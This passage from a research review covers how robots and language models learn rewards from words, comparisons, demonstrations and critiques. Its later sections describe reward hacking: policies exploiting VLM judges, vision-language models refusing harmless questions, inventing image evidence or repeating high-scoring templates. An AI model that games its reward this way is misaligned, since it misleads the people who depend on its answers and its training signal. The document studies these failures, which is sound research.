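But nothing so far shows the network what "larger" looks like, so it could satisfy both penalties by encoding colour in the first number. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, but the reason given is the same in both, so size is the simplest rule that fits.

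The researchers swapped the colours after training and measured how often each reward model still preferred the attempt with the larger cube. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used camera images and paired picking with pushing.

| Training | Picking | Placing | Picking, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% |
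| Two tasks, with reasons as an extra score | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe (strict version) | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% |

A score of 16.7% is far below chance, so those models were following the colour. Simply adding the reasons to the training data helped little. Most of the benefit came from a penalty that stops the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. Without it, ReCouPLe's average with swapped colours fell from 87.2% to 72.6%.

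Not every choice needs a reason. Accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Using 16 phrasings of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%. ReCouPLe's advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained on four tasks using exact positions. It led 77.3% to 70.7% on picking but trailed 86.0% to 90.7% on pulling.

A looser version of the method, suited to choices with several causes, requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else. In a test where the background colour was the false cue and the reasons varied, it scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks, while ordinary comparisons across both tasks scored 36.7% and 22.7%.

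A computer generated all the choices and reasons in these simulations from each task's known rule or reward, but people may give whichever reason comes to mind first. If the plate robot's owner says "because it's slower" when the distance from the glasses mattered just as much, the strict version will train the reward to ignore the distance.

### What to ignore in a demonstration

A demonstration is ambiguous in the same way as a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the person's actions would have been good, and usually many rewards fit. If someone guides a robot arm along a curve while it holds a coffee mug, they may be avoiding a laptop, staying near a person, or just moving in curves.

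At MIT, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a sentence to narrow this down. Their robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, such as the coordinates of its hand, the laptop and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction that came with the demonstration, for example "Stay away from the laptop", and marks which numbers matter. During training, the computer adds a random amount to each number marked irrelevant, one at a time, and penalises the reward model by the size of the change in its output:

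penalty = Σ |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|, summed over the irrelevant numbers

A reward model that had wrongly learned to care about the person's position would pay this penalty whenever that position shifted.

A reward model that received the same sentences as input but had no such penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well in simulation. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked less well than penalising them, especially when GPT-4o did the marking, because the reward model could not recover information that GPT-4o had wrongly deleted.

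Instructions are often vaguer than this. If someone says only "Stay away", the method gives GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the laptop suggests that the person meant the laptop. GPT-5 then suggests clearer instructions, which included the right one 76.4% of the time. Clarifying vague instructions raised the F1 score of the marks from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for clear instructions.

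Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured how far the path chosen using each learned reward fell short of the best available path. Compared with the model without the penalty, the shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's marks and 59.4% smaller with perfect marks.

This approach is risky because it trains the reward to ignore whatever the sentence leaves out. For example, an owner who says "keep the plates level" still cares about the wine glasses, but the trained reward would ignore them.

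### Editing the list of features

People can repair such omissions if their later corrections add to the earlier ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system, FLEX, that keeps a list of the features a robot pays attention to and edits it after each remark. The 2026 paper gives the example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", after which a language model makes three kinds of edit:

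- It adds the distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
- It generalises this to the distance to any electronic device.
- It removes the distance to a wooden bowl, which turns out not to matter.

The remarks settle only which features are on the list. The robot works out their weights from demonstrations.

In a simulated navigation task that required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that could only remove them scored 0.83. Asking the language model to rewrite the list freely in a single request scored 0.78. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, and they rated FLEX better at understanding what they meant than either of the restricted methods. The researchers had told them which preference to teach, so the study did not test their own preferences.

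FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which the researchers say breaks down for personal or unusual preferences. It would probably generalise "be careful with those glasses" to everything fragile, and it couldn't infer that two of the glasses were a wedding present and the rest came from a supermarket. FLEX also ignores degree, so "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" changes nothing if the laptop is already on the list.

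A physical push may convey degree better than a sentence. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines remarks with physical corrections, and participants in its user study ranked the combination above either kind of input alone. The rewards they taught this way also had lower errors. They did not find the combination significantly easier to use, perhaps because it requires two kinds of input at once.

### Critiques for language models

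Written criticism can also help when the reward is already known. A language model that fails a logic puzzle normally receives a reward of 0 and no indication of where it went wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add a critique from a judge during training. But users want a good answer the first time, when no critique is available. A model trained in the obvious way learns to use critiques in its second attempt, but its first attempt is usually only about as good as it would be after training without them.

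Their first solution, self-distillation, trains the model to give its corrected answer straight away:

1. The model answers a question several times, and the judge criticises each answer.
2. The model tries again with the critique in view.
3. The computer subtracts the average reward of the first answers from the reward of each second answer.
4. Training makes second answers with a positive result more likely as replies to the original question, without the critique, and those with a negative result less likely.

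Subtracting the average reward of the first answers in step 3 lets the model learn from its corrections even when they all succeed. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are correct and, after the critiques, all the second answers are. Subtracting the average of the first answers gives each second answer 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average of the second answers, as is common, would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

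The other solution trains the model to predict the judge's critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Every word of the critique then provides some training signal, even when all the answers are wrong.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with critiques from a much larger one, Qwen3-235B. These are scores for first attempts, without critiques:

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Critiques in view, ordinary training | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
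|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2024) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on puzzles like those used in training and much smaller in mathematics. The content of the critiques evidently mattered, since self-distillation worked much less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the judge had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it criticised and may have passed on some of its skill at solving the problems, so a user's brief complaint would probably teach the model less.

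In self-distillation, the reward still determines which revised answers the model learns to repeat. If a critique points out a fault that the reward doesn't measure, correcting that fault doesn't increase the reward. A critique used this way can help a model satisfy a misspecified reward sooner, but it can't reveal that the reward was wrong.

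## Do people convey more in words than by comparing two attempts?

Suppose the plate robot's owner has 32 possible remarks to choose from, all equally likely, and the software misreads one remark in five. If N is the number of possible answers and e is the share of errors, scattered evenly over the wrong answers, then each answer carries

log₂N − H(e) − e·log₂(N − 1) bits, where H(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

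Without errors, one remark out of 32 carries 5 bits. Errors remove 0.72 bits because there is no way to tell which remarks the software misread, and another 0.99 because a misread remark could have been any of the 31 others, leaving about 3.3 bits. A comparison has only two possible answers, so with the same error rate it carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. One remark carries about as much information as twelve comparisons. Even if the software misread half of all remarks, each would still carry 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit from an error-free comparison.

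Picking one reward out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which requires at least four of these remarks or 36 of these comparisons. The advantage of words is smaller when measured by time: if a remark takes twenty seconds and a comparison takes four, words convey information only about 2.4 times as fast.

This calculation overstates how much words convey. People don't use all remarks equally often. If the owner complains about speed half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining 31 remarks, the 5 bits drop to 3.5, even if no remark is misread. And if the 32 remarks are eight wishes in four wordings each, they can convey at most 3 bits.

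A remark chosen from many possible ones may also reveal only a little about the reward. In the example with 1,024 candidates, the owner cared about five things, and each had one of four possible weights. A remark that settled the weight for distance from the glasses would leave 256 candidates, so it would provide 2 bits of information about the reward, however many other things the owner could have said. It would provide more only if the choice of topic also revealed something about the other weights.

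Errors may also be systematic. If the software always takes "the glasses" to mean the owner's spectacles, repeating the remark won't help. And the owner's real wish may not be among the 32 remarks, a case the formula doesn't cover.

### Why a hint can be worth thousands of guesses

There is a more rigorous argument for words, which doesn't depend on counting remarks. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a learner who must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S possibilities for each step. They prove how the difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has the same structure:

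| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | For the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S to the power L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| What that step should have been | L | 4 |
| The whole correct sequence | A constant | 1 |

The last column ignores constant factors, so it gives only a rough idea of the number of attempts. The gap is huge because somebody who has guessed one of 10,000 combinations is already almost certain to hear "wrong". The first such answer carries about 0.0015 bits. Naming the first wrong dial takes only a word or two but carries about 0.52 bits, roughly 350 times as much.

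The proofs assume that the learner can work out which possibilities a piece of feedback rules out, that the truth is among the possibilities considered, and that the feedback isn't biased. They also compare words with a score, not with a choice between two attempts. But such a choice has a similar weakness to a score. If the robot breaks the glasses in both clips, a person who picks the better clip hasn't told it to stop.

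### LILO's sixteen comparisons

*LILO* puts a number on the advantage. It deals with problems where each trial is expensive and somebody has to judge the results, such as choosing the thickness of a car's structural parts to balance weight against crash safety. Each round goes like this:

1. The computer tries out a few designs and records the outcomes.
2. A language model asks the person questions about their aims or about particular outcomes, and the person answers in free text.
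3. The language model reads all the answers so far and predicts which of two outcomes the person would prefer. It does this for up to 64 pairs.
4. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a score for every design and the uncertainty of each estimate, is fitted to these labels.
5. The computer uses the scores and uncertainties to choose the next designs.

The fourth step uses a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula:

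P(A over B) = Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / (√2·λ))

Here g is the estimated score, λ is the amount of noise in the labels, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. With λ = 1, a lead of two points gives A a 92% chance of winning, compared with 88% under Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a designer writes, "Anything over 1,700 kilograms is too heavy, and below that I only care about the passenger." That one message is enough to tell which attempt the designer would prefer in many pairs, including pairs the designer has never seen. The 64 labels contain no information about the designer that wasn't in the messages. They put that information in a form the statistical model can use and add the language model's common sense.

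The researchers ran eight rounds on each of ten test problems. LILO led early with only one message per round, while the comparison methods received 8 to 16 comparisons per round. Those methods caught up later, which makes sense if people mention the most important things first and details last.

Turning messages into comparisons also worked better than asking the language model for a score between 0 and 1, as RL-VLM-F had found with pictures. When the language model proposed new designs instead of letting the statistical model choose them, progress tended to stall. In a separate test on tuning a system that summarises news articles, LILO merely matched the comparison method when that method could compare all six pairs of new results in each round.

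The 8 to 16 comparisons match the twelve calculated above only by coincidence. LILO's comparisons contained no errors, so each could carry a full bit. More importantly, no people took part. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the person, using a written description of the exact function that defined its preferences. Those preferences were therefore settled from the start, and the model could explain them. A real designer may discover that they care about the look of the car only after seeing an ugly one. In the main experiments, the same model also interpreted the answers, so speaker and listener used words in the same way.

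### Ten people, half an hour and 153 comparisons

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, did ask real people. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Everyone used three methods, in varying order:

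| Method | Average time | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or typed remarks | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparisons | 30 min (the limit) | No, about 41 of 153 |

The remarks ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model turned them into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's side, and gave a reason for each rule. Participants found giving remarks less demanding than making comparisons on every measure of workload, including frustration and physical effort.

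The comparisons took about 44 seconds each, roughly ten times as long as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The method was also unusually wasteful because it used every possible pair instead of selecting informative ones. The questionnaire was faster than either comparisons or words. People can tick boxes if designers already know which three settings matter, but words are more useful when nobody has listed the settings.

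Participants mostly approved of the rules derived from their remarks, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But because nobody finished the comparisons, Shankar and colleagues couldn't check whether comparisons would have led to better or worse behaviour. The study shows that words were much less tiring for these participants, but not that words conveyed more. Yang and colleagues' participants, who had no such time limit, took only slightly less time with typed remarks than with comparisons.

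### Do people leave out too much, or put in too much?

People can also describe a task incorrectly. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can specify an objective directly. Participants watched a video of a robot doing something, such as picking up a suitcase and putting it down somewhere else. They then specified that behaviour in two ways. For a goal, they ticked which of six or seven listed facts should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking certain actions when certain facts were true.

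The paper gives exact definitions for mistakes that people usually discuss loosely:

- A specification is correct if the behaviour in the video is one of the best possible under it.
- It is underspecified if some other behaviour does equally well.
- It is overspecified if it singles out the right behaviour, but a shorter specification would have done so too. Length means the number of facts in a goal, or the number of entries other than zero in a reward table.

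By these definitions, "plates in the sink" could be both correct and underspecified if a careful route and one through the wine glasses took equally long, so a correct specification isn't necessarily safe.

Fifteen people each specified three tasks in both ways. The results surprised the researchers, who had expected goals to be easier, so they ran two follow-ups. In the first, the videos also marked when facts stopped being true. In the second, people gave points for facts but not actions, on a single navigation task.

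| Version | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 8 (18%) | 21 (47%) |
| Videos with changing facts marked | 15 | 11 (73%) | 10 (67%) |
| Points for facts alone | 15 | 10 (67%) | 10 (67%) |

The most common mistake people made with goals was to describe the procedure instead of the end state. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end, and this made the goal impossible. The same mistake matters less in a reward table, because a few points for holding the suitcase can be harmless. Once the videos made the changes obvious, the difference between goals and reward tables disappeared. The follow-ups were small, but they give no sign that goals are easier to get right.

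People nevertheless strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier, and a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. Finding a description easy to give is evidently poor evidence that it is right. People who only had to predict a robot's behaviour from a finished specification did about equally well with goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

Another surprise was that people included too much information more often than too little. Of the 70 correct specifications in the three versions, 63 were overspecified, 4 were underspecified and 3 were exactly right. Incomplete goals counted as incorrect, but very few of the incorrect goals were merely incomplete, and most contained facts that didn't belong.

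This shouldn't reassure the owner of the wine glasses, because Rani and colleagues put every relevant fact on the screen, while someone writing an ordinary sentence has to remember unprompted that glasses can break. The study also included no free-form language and no pairwise comparisons, so it is evidence about what people can state explicitly, not about which of those two methods is better.

### Six kinds of feedback, all simulated

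Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made the broadest comparison. They trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of feedback of each of six kinds, then trained policies on those rewards in ten simulated environments, mostly walking, swimming and driving:

| Kind | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10 for one clip |
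| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A clip and an improved version of it |
| Description | A number for how good a type of situation is |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two types of situation |

The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally gave the best results. Demonstrations did best in the swimming task, and other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions also held up better than most other kinds when the researchers added errors.

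These descriptions contained no words, so the result is weaker evidence for words than it seems. A computer sorted the recorded states and actions into groups and gave each group its average true reward. Ten thousand such numbers describe the true reward in fairly fine detail, and no person could supply them. Each number also carries far more than one bit, so using the same number of pieces of each kind of feedback doesn't make the test fair. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several kinds at once, uses different amounts in its grid worlds: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. Such choices can determine which kind performs best.

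Combining all six kinds helped less than one might expect. Averaging the six rewards did as well as the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average of the six kinds used separately. If one reward is badly wrong, its errors carry over into the combined reward.

### When the robot explains what it doesn't know

Words can also go from the robot to the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug by guiding it through the motion. The person keeps the mug upright but lets its distance from a laptop vary. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think of it.

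Their model of the person shows why. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is the total for feature i, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two explanations.

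The method therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations:

1. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.
2. The computer measures how much each remaining feature varies, and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter.
3. The robot says, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.
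4. The computer learns the reward from both sets. It relies on the new demonstrations for the feature the robot named and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot explained what it was unsure about. In another, it only showed what it would do, and in a third it asked for more demonstrations without comment. The quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 with explanations, but fell by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour and by 0.018 when it asked without comment. On this scale, 1 is the whole range between the worst and best trajectories.

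Only the explanation helped, and only slightly. Most of the benefit came from step 4. When the researchers gave all demonstrations equal weight, the reward got worse even with explanations (−0.017). When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically clear. The explanation seems to have helped mainly because the computer could learn from it what the person was now paying attention to. People who had only watched the robot often guessed wrong about what it had misunderstood.

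Explanations didn't significantly reduce the workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see what the robot would do, and two preferred neither. The robot always named the right feature in this study, which it wouldn't always do in practice.

### Asking about what was left unsaid

Guiding a robot arm is hard, and it seems unfair to ask someone who has just struggled with it to do more. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot ask for comparisons instead. The robot first sorts the features as before. It then keeps its weight estimates for features the person demonstrated well, discards those for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

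The robot then picks the pair of trajectories for which it expects the person's answer to be most informative, using the same measure as Bıyık and colleagues. Suppose it has already learned that the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but has no information about whether they mind it passing close to people. If two trajectories differ only in their distance from the laptop, the robot expects the person to choose the one farther from it 88% of the time, whether or not they mind the mug passing close to people, so the answer carries no information about that preference. If the trajectories differ only in their distance from people, the answer carries 0.47 bits of information about it.

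In simulation, this raised the quality of the reward by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that trusts the demonstrations throughout. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered such questions, with and without the adjusted beliefs, and with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. These participants reported far less physical demand than the people who had guided the robot arm in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a 100-point scale), but similar mental effort.

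However, the researchers told people what to care about instead of using people's own preferences, so that there would be a true reward to measure against. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features.

In simulations with one neglected feature, directing people's attention with explanations helped at first but then made the reward worse. Someone who thinks only about the laptop can say which trajectory is better for it, but the robot can't learn from that answer how much the laptop matters compared with spilling the coffee. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Perhaps for this reason, people didn't significantly prefer the version with explanations, even though it was easier. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do it.

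### Saving people's answers for doubtful cases

Another way to get more out of comparisons is to let a model answer the easy ones. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, present a method called ROVED. The user writes a sentence such as "open the door", and a model similar to CLIP labels each pair of clips according to which fits the sentence better. The computer then checks how surprising each label is to the reward model it is training:

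- If the label isn't very surprising, the computer accepts it.
- If the reward model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand, the computer assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- In between, it puts the pair on a list of uncertain cases and sends some of them to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large VLM.

The oracle's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the similarity model, so the automatic labels improve as well. In a test where the answers trained only the reward model, success rose at first and later fell.

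On most of the eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED needed half as many oracle answers as an established method that relies on those answers alone. On the three hardest, it needed 64% to 80% fewer. A similarity model already trained on one task could also help with a related one. In the best case, 2,500 answers then produced the same result as 25,000. At four seconds per answer, that is just under three hours instead of 28.

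With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F with half the queries. The saving matters because the large model took about 5 seconds per answer and the similarity model less than a hundredth of a second. But Ghosh and colleagues report no experiments with human participants, so nobody knows how people would cope with mostly hard questions, and clips that are hard for the software to compare may well be hard for people too.

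The sorting rule detects only disagreement between two models, so it can miss errors they share. If neither model accounts for the wine glasses, a clip in which the robot breaks them can win its comparison without causing any disagreement, and the owner never sees it. Merker, Walker and Bobu's robot comes closer to finding such a gap because it looks for features on which the person has given too little guidance, but it considers only features already on its list.

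### When comparisons are the better choice

Some preferences are hard to put into words, even for people who hold them firmly. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour, with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower score because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. Clumsiness is easy to see but very hard to define in a sentence that covers every movement a robot might make.

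Comparisons are also useful for settling trade-offs. Most people can say they care about both the price and the length of a journey, but few could say how many dollars a minute is worth to them. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), a person first describes the task in words and keeps asking why each aim matters, until "avoid traffic" has become "minimize time". These aims are turned into measurable quantities, and a procedure removes the redundant ones. Comparisons are then used to set the weights, much as in EARS, the method that compares imagined outcomes.

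Each comparison rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and the computer generates pairs that cut it roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to n·log(n/ε), where n is the number of weights and ε is the acceptable error. Five weights with an error of 0.01 would take about 45 questions, give or take a constant factor. The method assumes that every answer is right, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. Shi and Knox haven't tested it with people, who would presumably start to make mistakes once the two options became nearly equal.

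In principle, comparisons can narrow down the reward more than demonstrations can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparing all possible trajectories leaves fewer candidate rewards than all possible demonstrations or corrected trajectories. A demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as others with the same starting point, while a comparison can also rank trajectories with different starting points, such as a slow job on a crowded table and a quick one on an empty table. The proof assumes a complete set of answers, so it doesn't show how quickly each kind of feedback narrows the candidates, and it doesn't cover spoken remarks.

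A comparison also records which clip a person chose without any need to interpret language, although the software may still draw the wrong conclusion from that choice. Each click takes little effort, and Yang and colleagues' participants found clicking somewhat more convenient than typing. But Shankar and colleagues' participants became exhausted by the number of comparisons.

A better interface can reduce that number. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a tool that lets experts compare groups of attempts instead of one pair at a time. After 21 minutes of feedback with each tool, the average reward of the trained policies was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups did better in seven of ten sessions, which would happen by chance about one time in six, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

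## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard on a reward given in words?

A description used as a reward may leave something out. For example, "plates in the sink" doesn't mention the wine glasses. The model that reads the description may also misjudge an attempt, for instance by counting a plate held over the sink as being in it. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, so it tends to find both kinds of error.

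Training can turn a judge's small error rate into a large problem. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, and an untrained robot policy clears the table once in 1,000 attempts. The judge then rewards about ten failures along with the one success, so most of the rewards reinforce the wrong behaviour. This may do little harm if the failures have nothing in common. But if they share a feature, such as the robot's arm hiding the table from the camera, the policy learns to repeat it, and the judge's error rate climbs far above 1%.

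A richer description reduces omissions because it can mention the glasses. It can also reduce misjudgements by specifying what the judge should look for, although a longer description gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. Adding detail doesn't weaken the search, but it leaves fewer flaws in the reward to find.

Rocamonde and colleagues warned about both omissions and misjudgements in 2023. They expected the risk of misspecification to grow as tasks became too complex to describe in a single sentence, and they left open how reliable rewards given in words would be under heavy training.

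### More reward, but no assembled nut

In a simulated experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, a small open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, was given the video so far and asked to output 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. This output was the reward. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never assembled the nut.

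The VLM's classifications of expert demonstrations largely explain this. It classified as successful only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg, but 5.3% of those in which it wasn't, so an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

Asking the VLM for a verdict at every step made this worse, because the policy could collect the same undeserved reward repeatedly. The researchers did this to make the effect easy to see, and in their other experiments the VLM judged each attempt once, at the end. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem with image-sentence similarity, which gives small positive scores to irrelevant movements. A policy can accumulate these scores without making progress, like the robot that kept hold of the cabinet handle. To prevent this, they measure typical scores during the first 10,000 steps, use them to set a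 threshold, and shrink any score below it to almost zero.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

The remedy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, called Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM as it is and improves the sentence it reads. It needs a handful of demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot:

1. The computer cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and stop at different points. A label records whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.
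2. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction.
3. The judge tries the new instruction on all the clips. The computer keeps it only if it raises the score below.
4. The process repeats 100 times. The computer runs the whole search ten times from different starting points and keeps the best instruction.

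score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

Because of the small weight, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. In a task where the robot had to put a can in the right place, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.749, and the best new one scored 1 + 0.01 × 0.688 ≈ 1.007. An instruction that made the judge always answer 0 would score 1.000, nearly as much. Searches sometimes got stuck on such instructions, so the researchers ran ten.

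| Task | Finished clips accepted, before and after | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

On the square nut task, the judge now missed most successes, but the policy still learned better than with the original instruction. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more damage than missed successes.

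Across four tasks in the Meta-World simulator, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. The robot learned almost nothing from RoboReward or RoboCLIP on the same tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a manually written success test based on the position of the robot's hand. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

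The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look because they come from the same clips that the computer used to choose the instructions, and every clip comes from a successful demonstration. The judge has therefore learned to reject successful attempts that aren't finished yet, which differ from the unusual failures a policy may produce during training. The researchers also warn that an instruction may stop working if the camera or the scene changes.

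The new instructions work for the VLM that judges the attempts, but not necessarily for the user. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM classifies it as red when the gripper holds it. Another, for closing a box, counts an attempt as successful only if the box is also off the table, which was not part of the original task. Both instructions helped in training, but a user would have trouble recognising their request in them.

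### When the policy is a vision-language model

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained VLMs to answer questions about images. In the main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers found three kinds of hacking:

- In decision hacking, the model makes whichever choice the reward favours, such as refusing harmless questions.
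- In evidence hacking, it mentions details of the image to earn a bonus, whether or not they are there.
- In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

Most of the rewards were simple rules, so the results bear more directly on cheap automatic checks than on written descriptions. One reward considered only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. Another also compared keywords with a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger VLM from the same family then judged whether each answer had exploited its reward. These are the shares of answers it classed as hacking, on questions with a clear right response:

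| Size of the policy (parameters) | Form only | With reference answer | With keyword check for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models whose reward included a correct reference answer, but neither change eliminated hacking. After the largest model was trained on the form-only reward, the large VLM rated 54.9% of its answers worse than those it gave before training. When the reward included the reference answer, average quality improved slightly, but 26.4% of answers still got worse. Questions on the border between safe and risky increased hacking under every reward.

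The evidence check required more than the reference answer alone, but it increased hacking at every size because a model could satisfy it by naming likely objects. On a separate chart task, where a VLM checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether the check helps depends on how reliable it is. This is plausible, but their comparison changed both the task and the check.

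Yao and colleagues also measured the rate of hacking among only the answers whose reward had risen since reinforcement learning began. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and the reward rose for 50 answers, 30 of them hacks. The overall rate is 40%, but the rate among improved answers is 60%, so the reward rose disproportionately for hacks. They found this pattern in several settings and take it as proof that training created new failures, though the measure doesn't check whether the original answers were already hacks.

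One experiment used a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. In models with 8 billion parameters, one training algorithm produced reward hacking in 45.5% of answers and another in about 67%. The reward was the same, so the difference came from how the algorithms optimized it.

### A weak judge for a detailed rubric

A rubric contains far more detail than a sentence but still leaves the judge plenty of room for error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric, and computed the reward from the weights of the criteria met. One set of policies learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other from a stronger one,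 GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge had begun to credit ten equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected the same four, the rate would be 40%.

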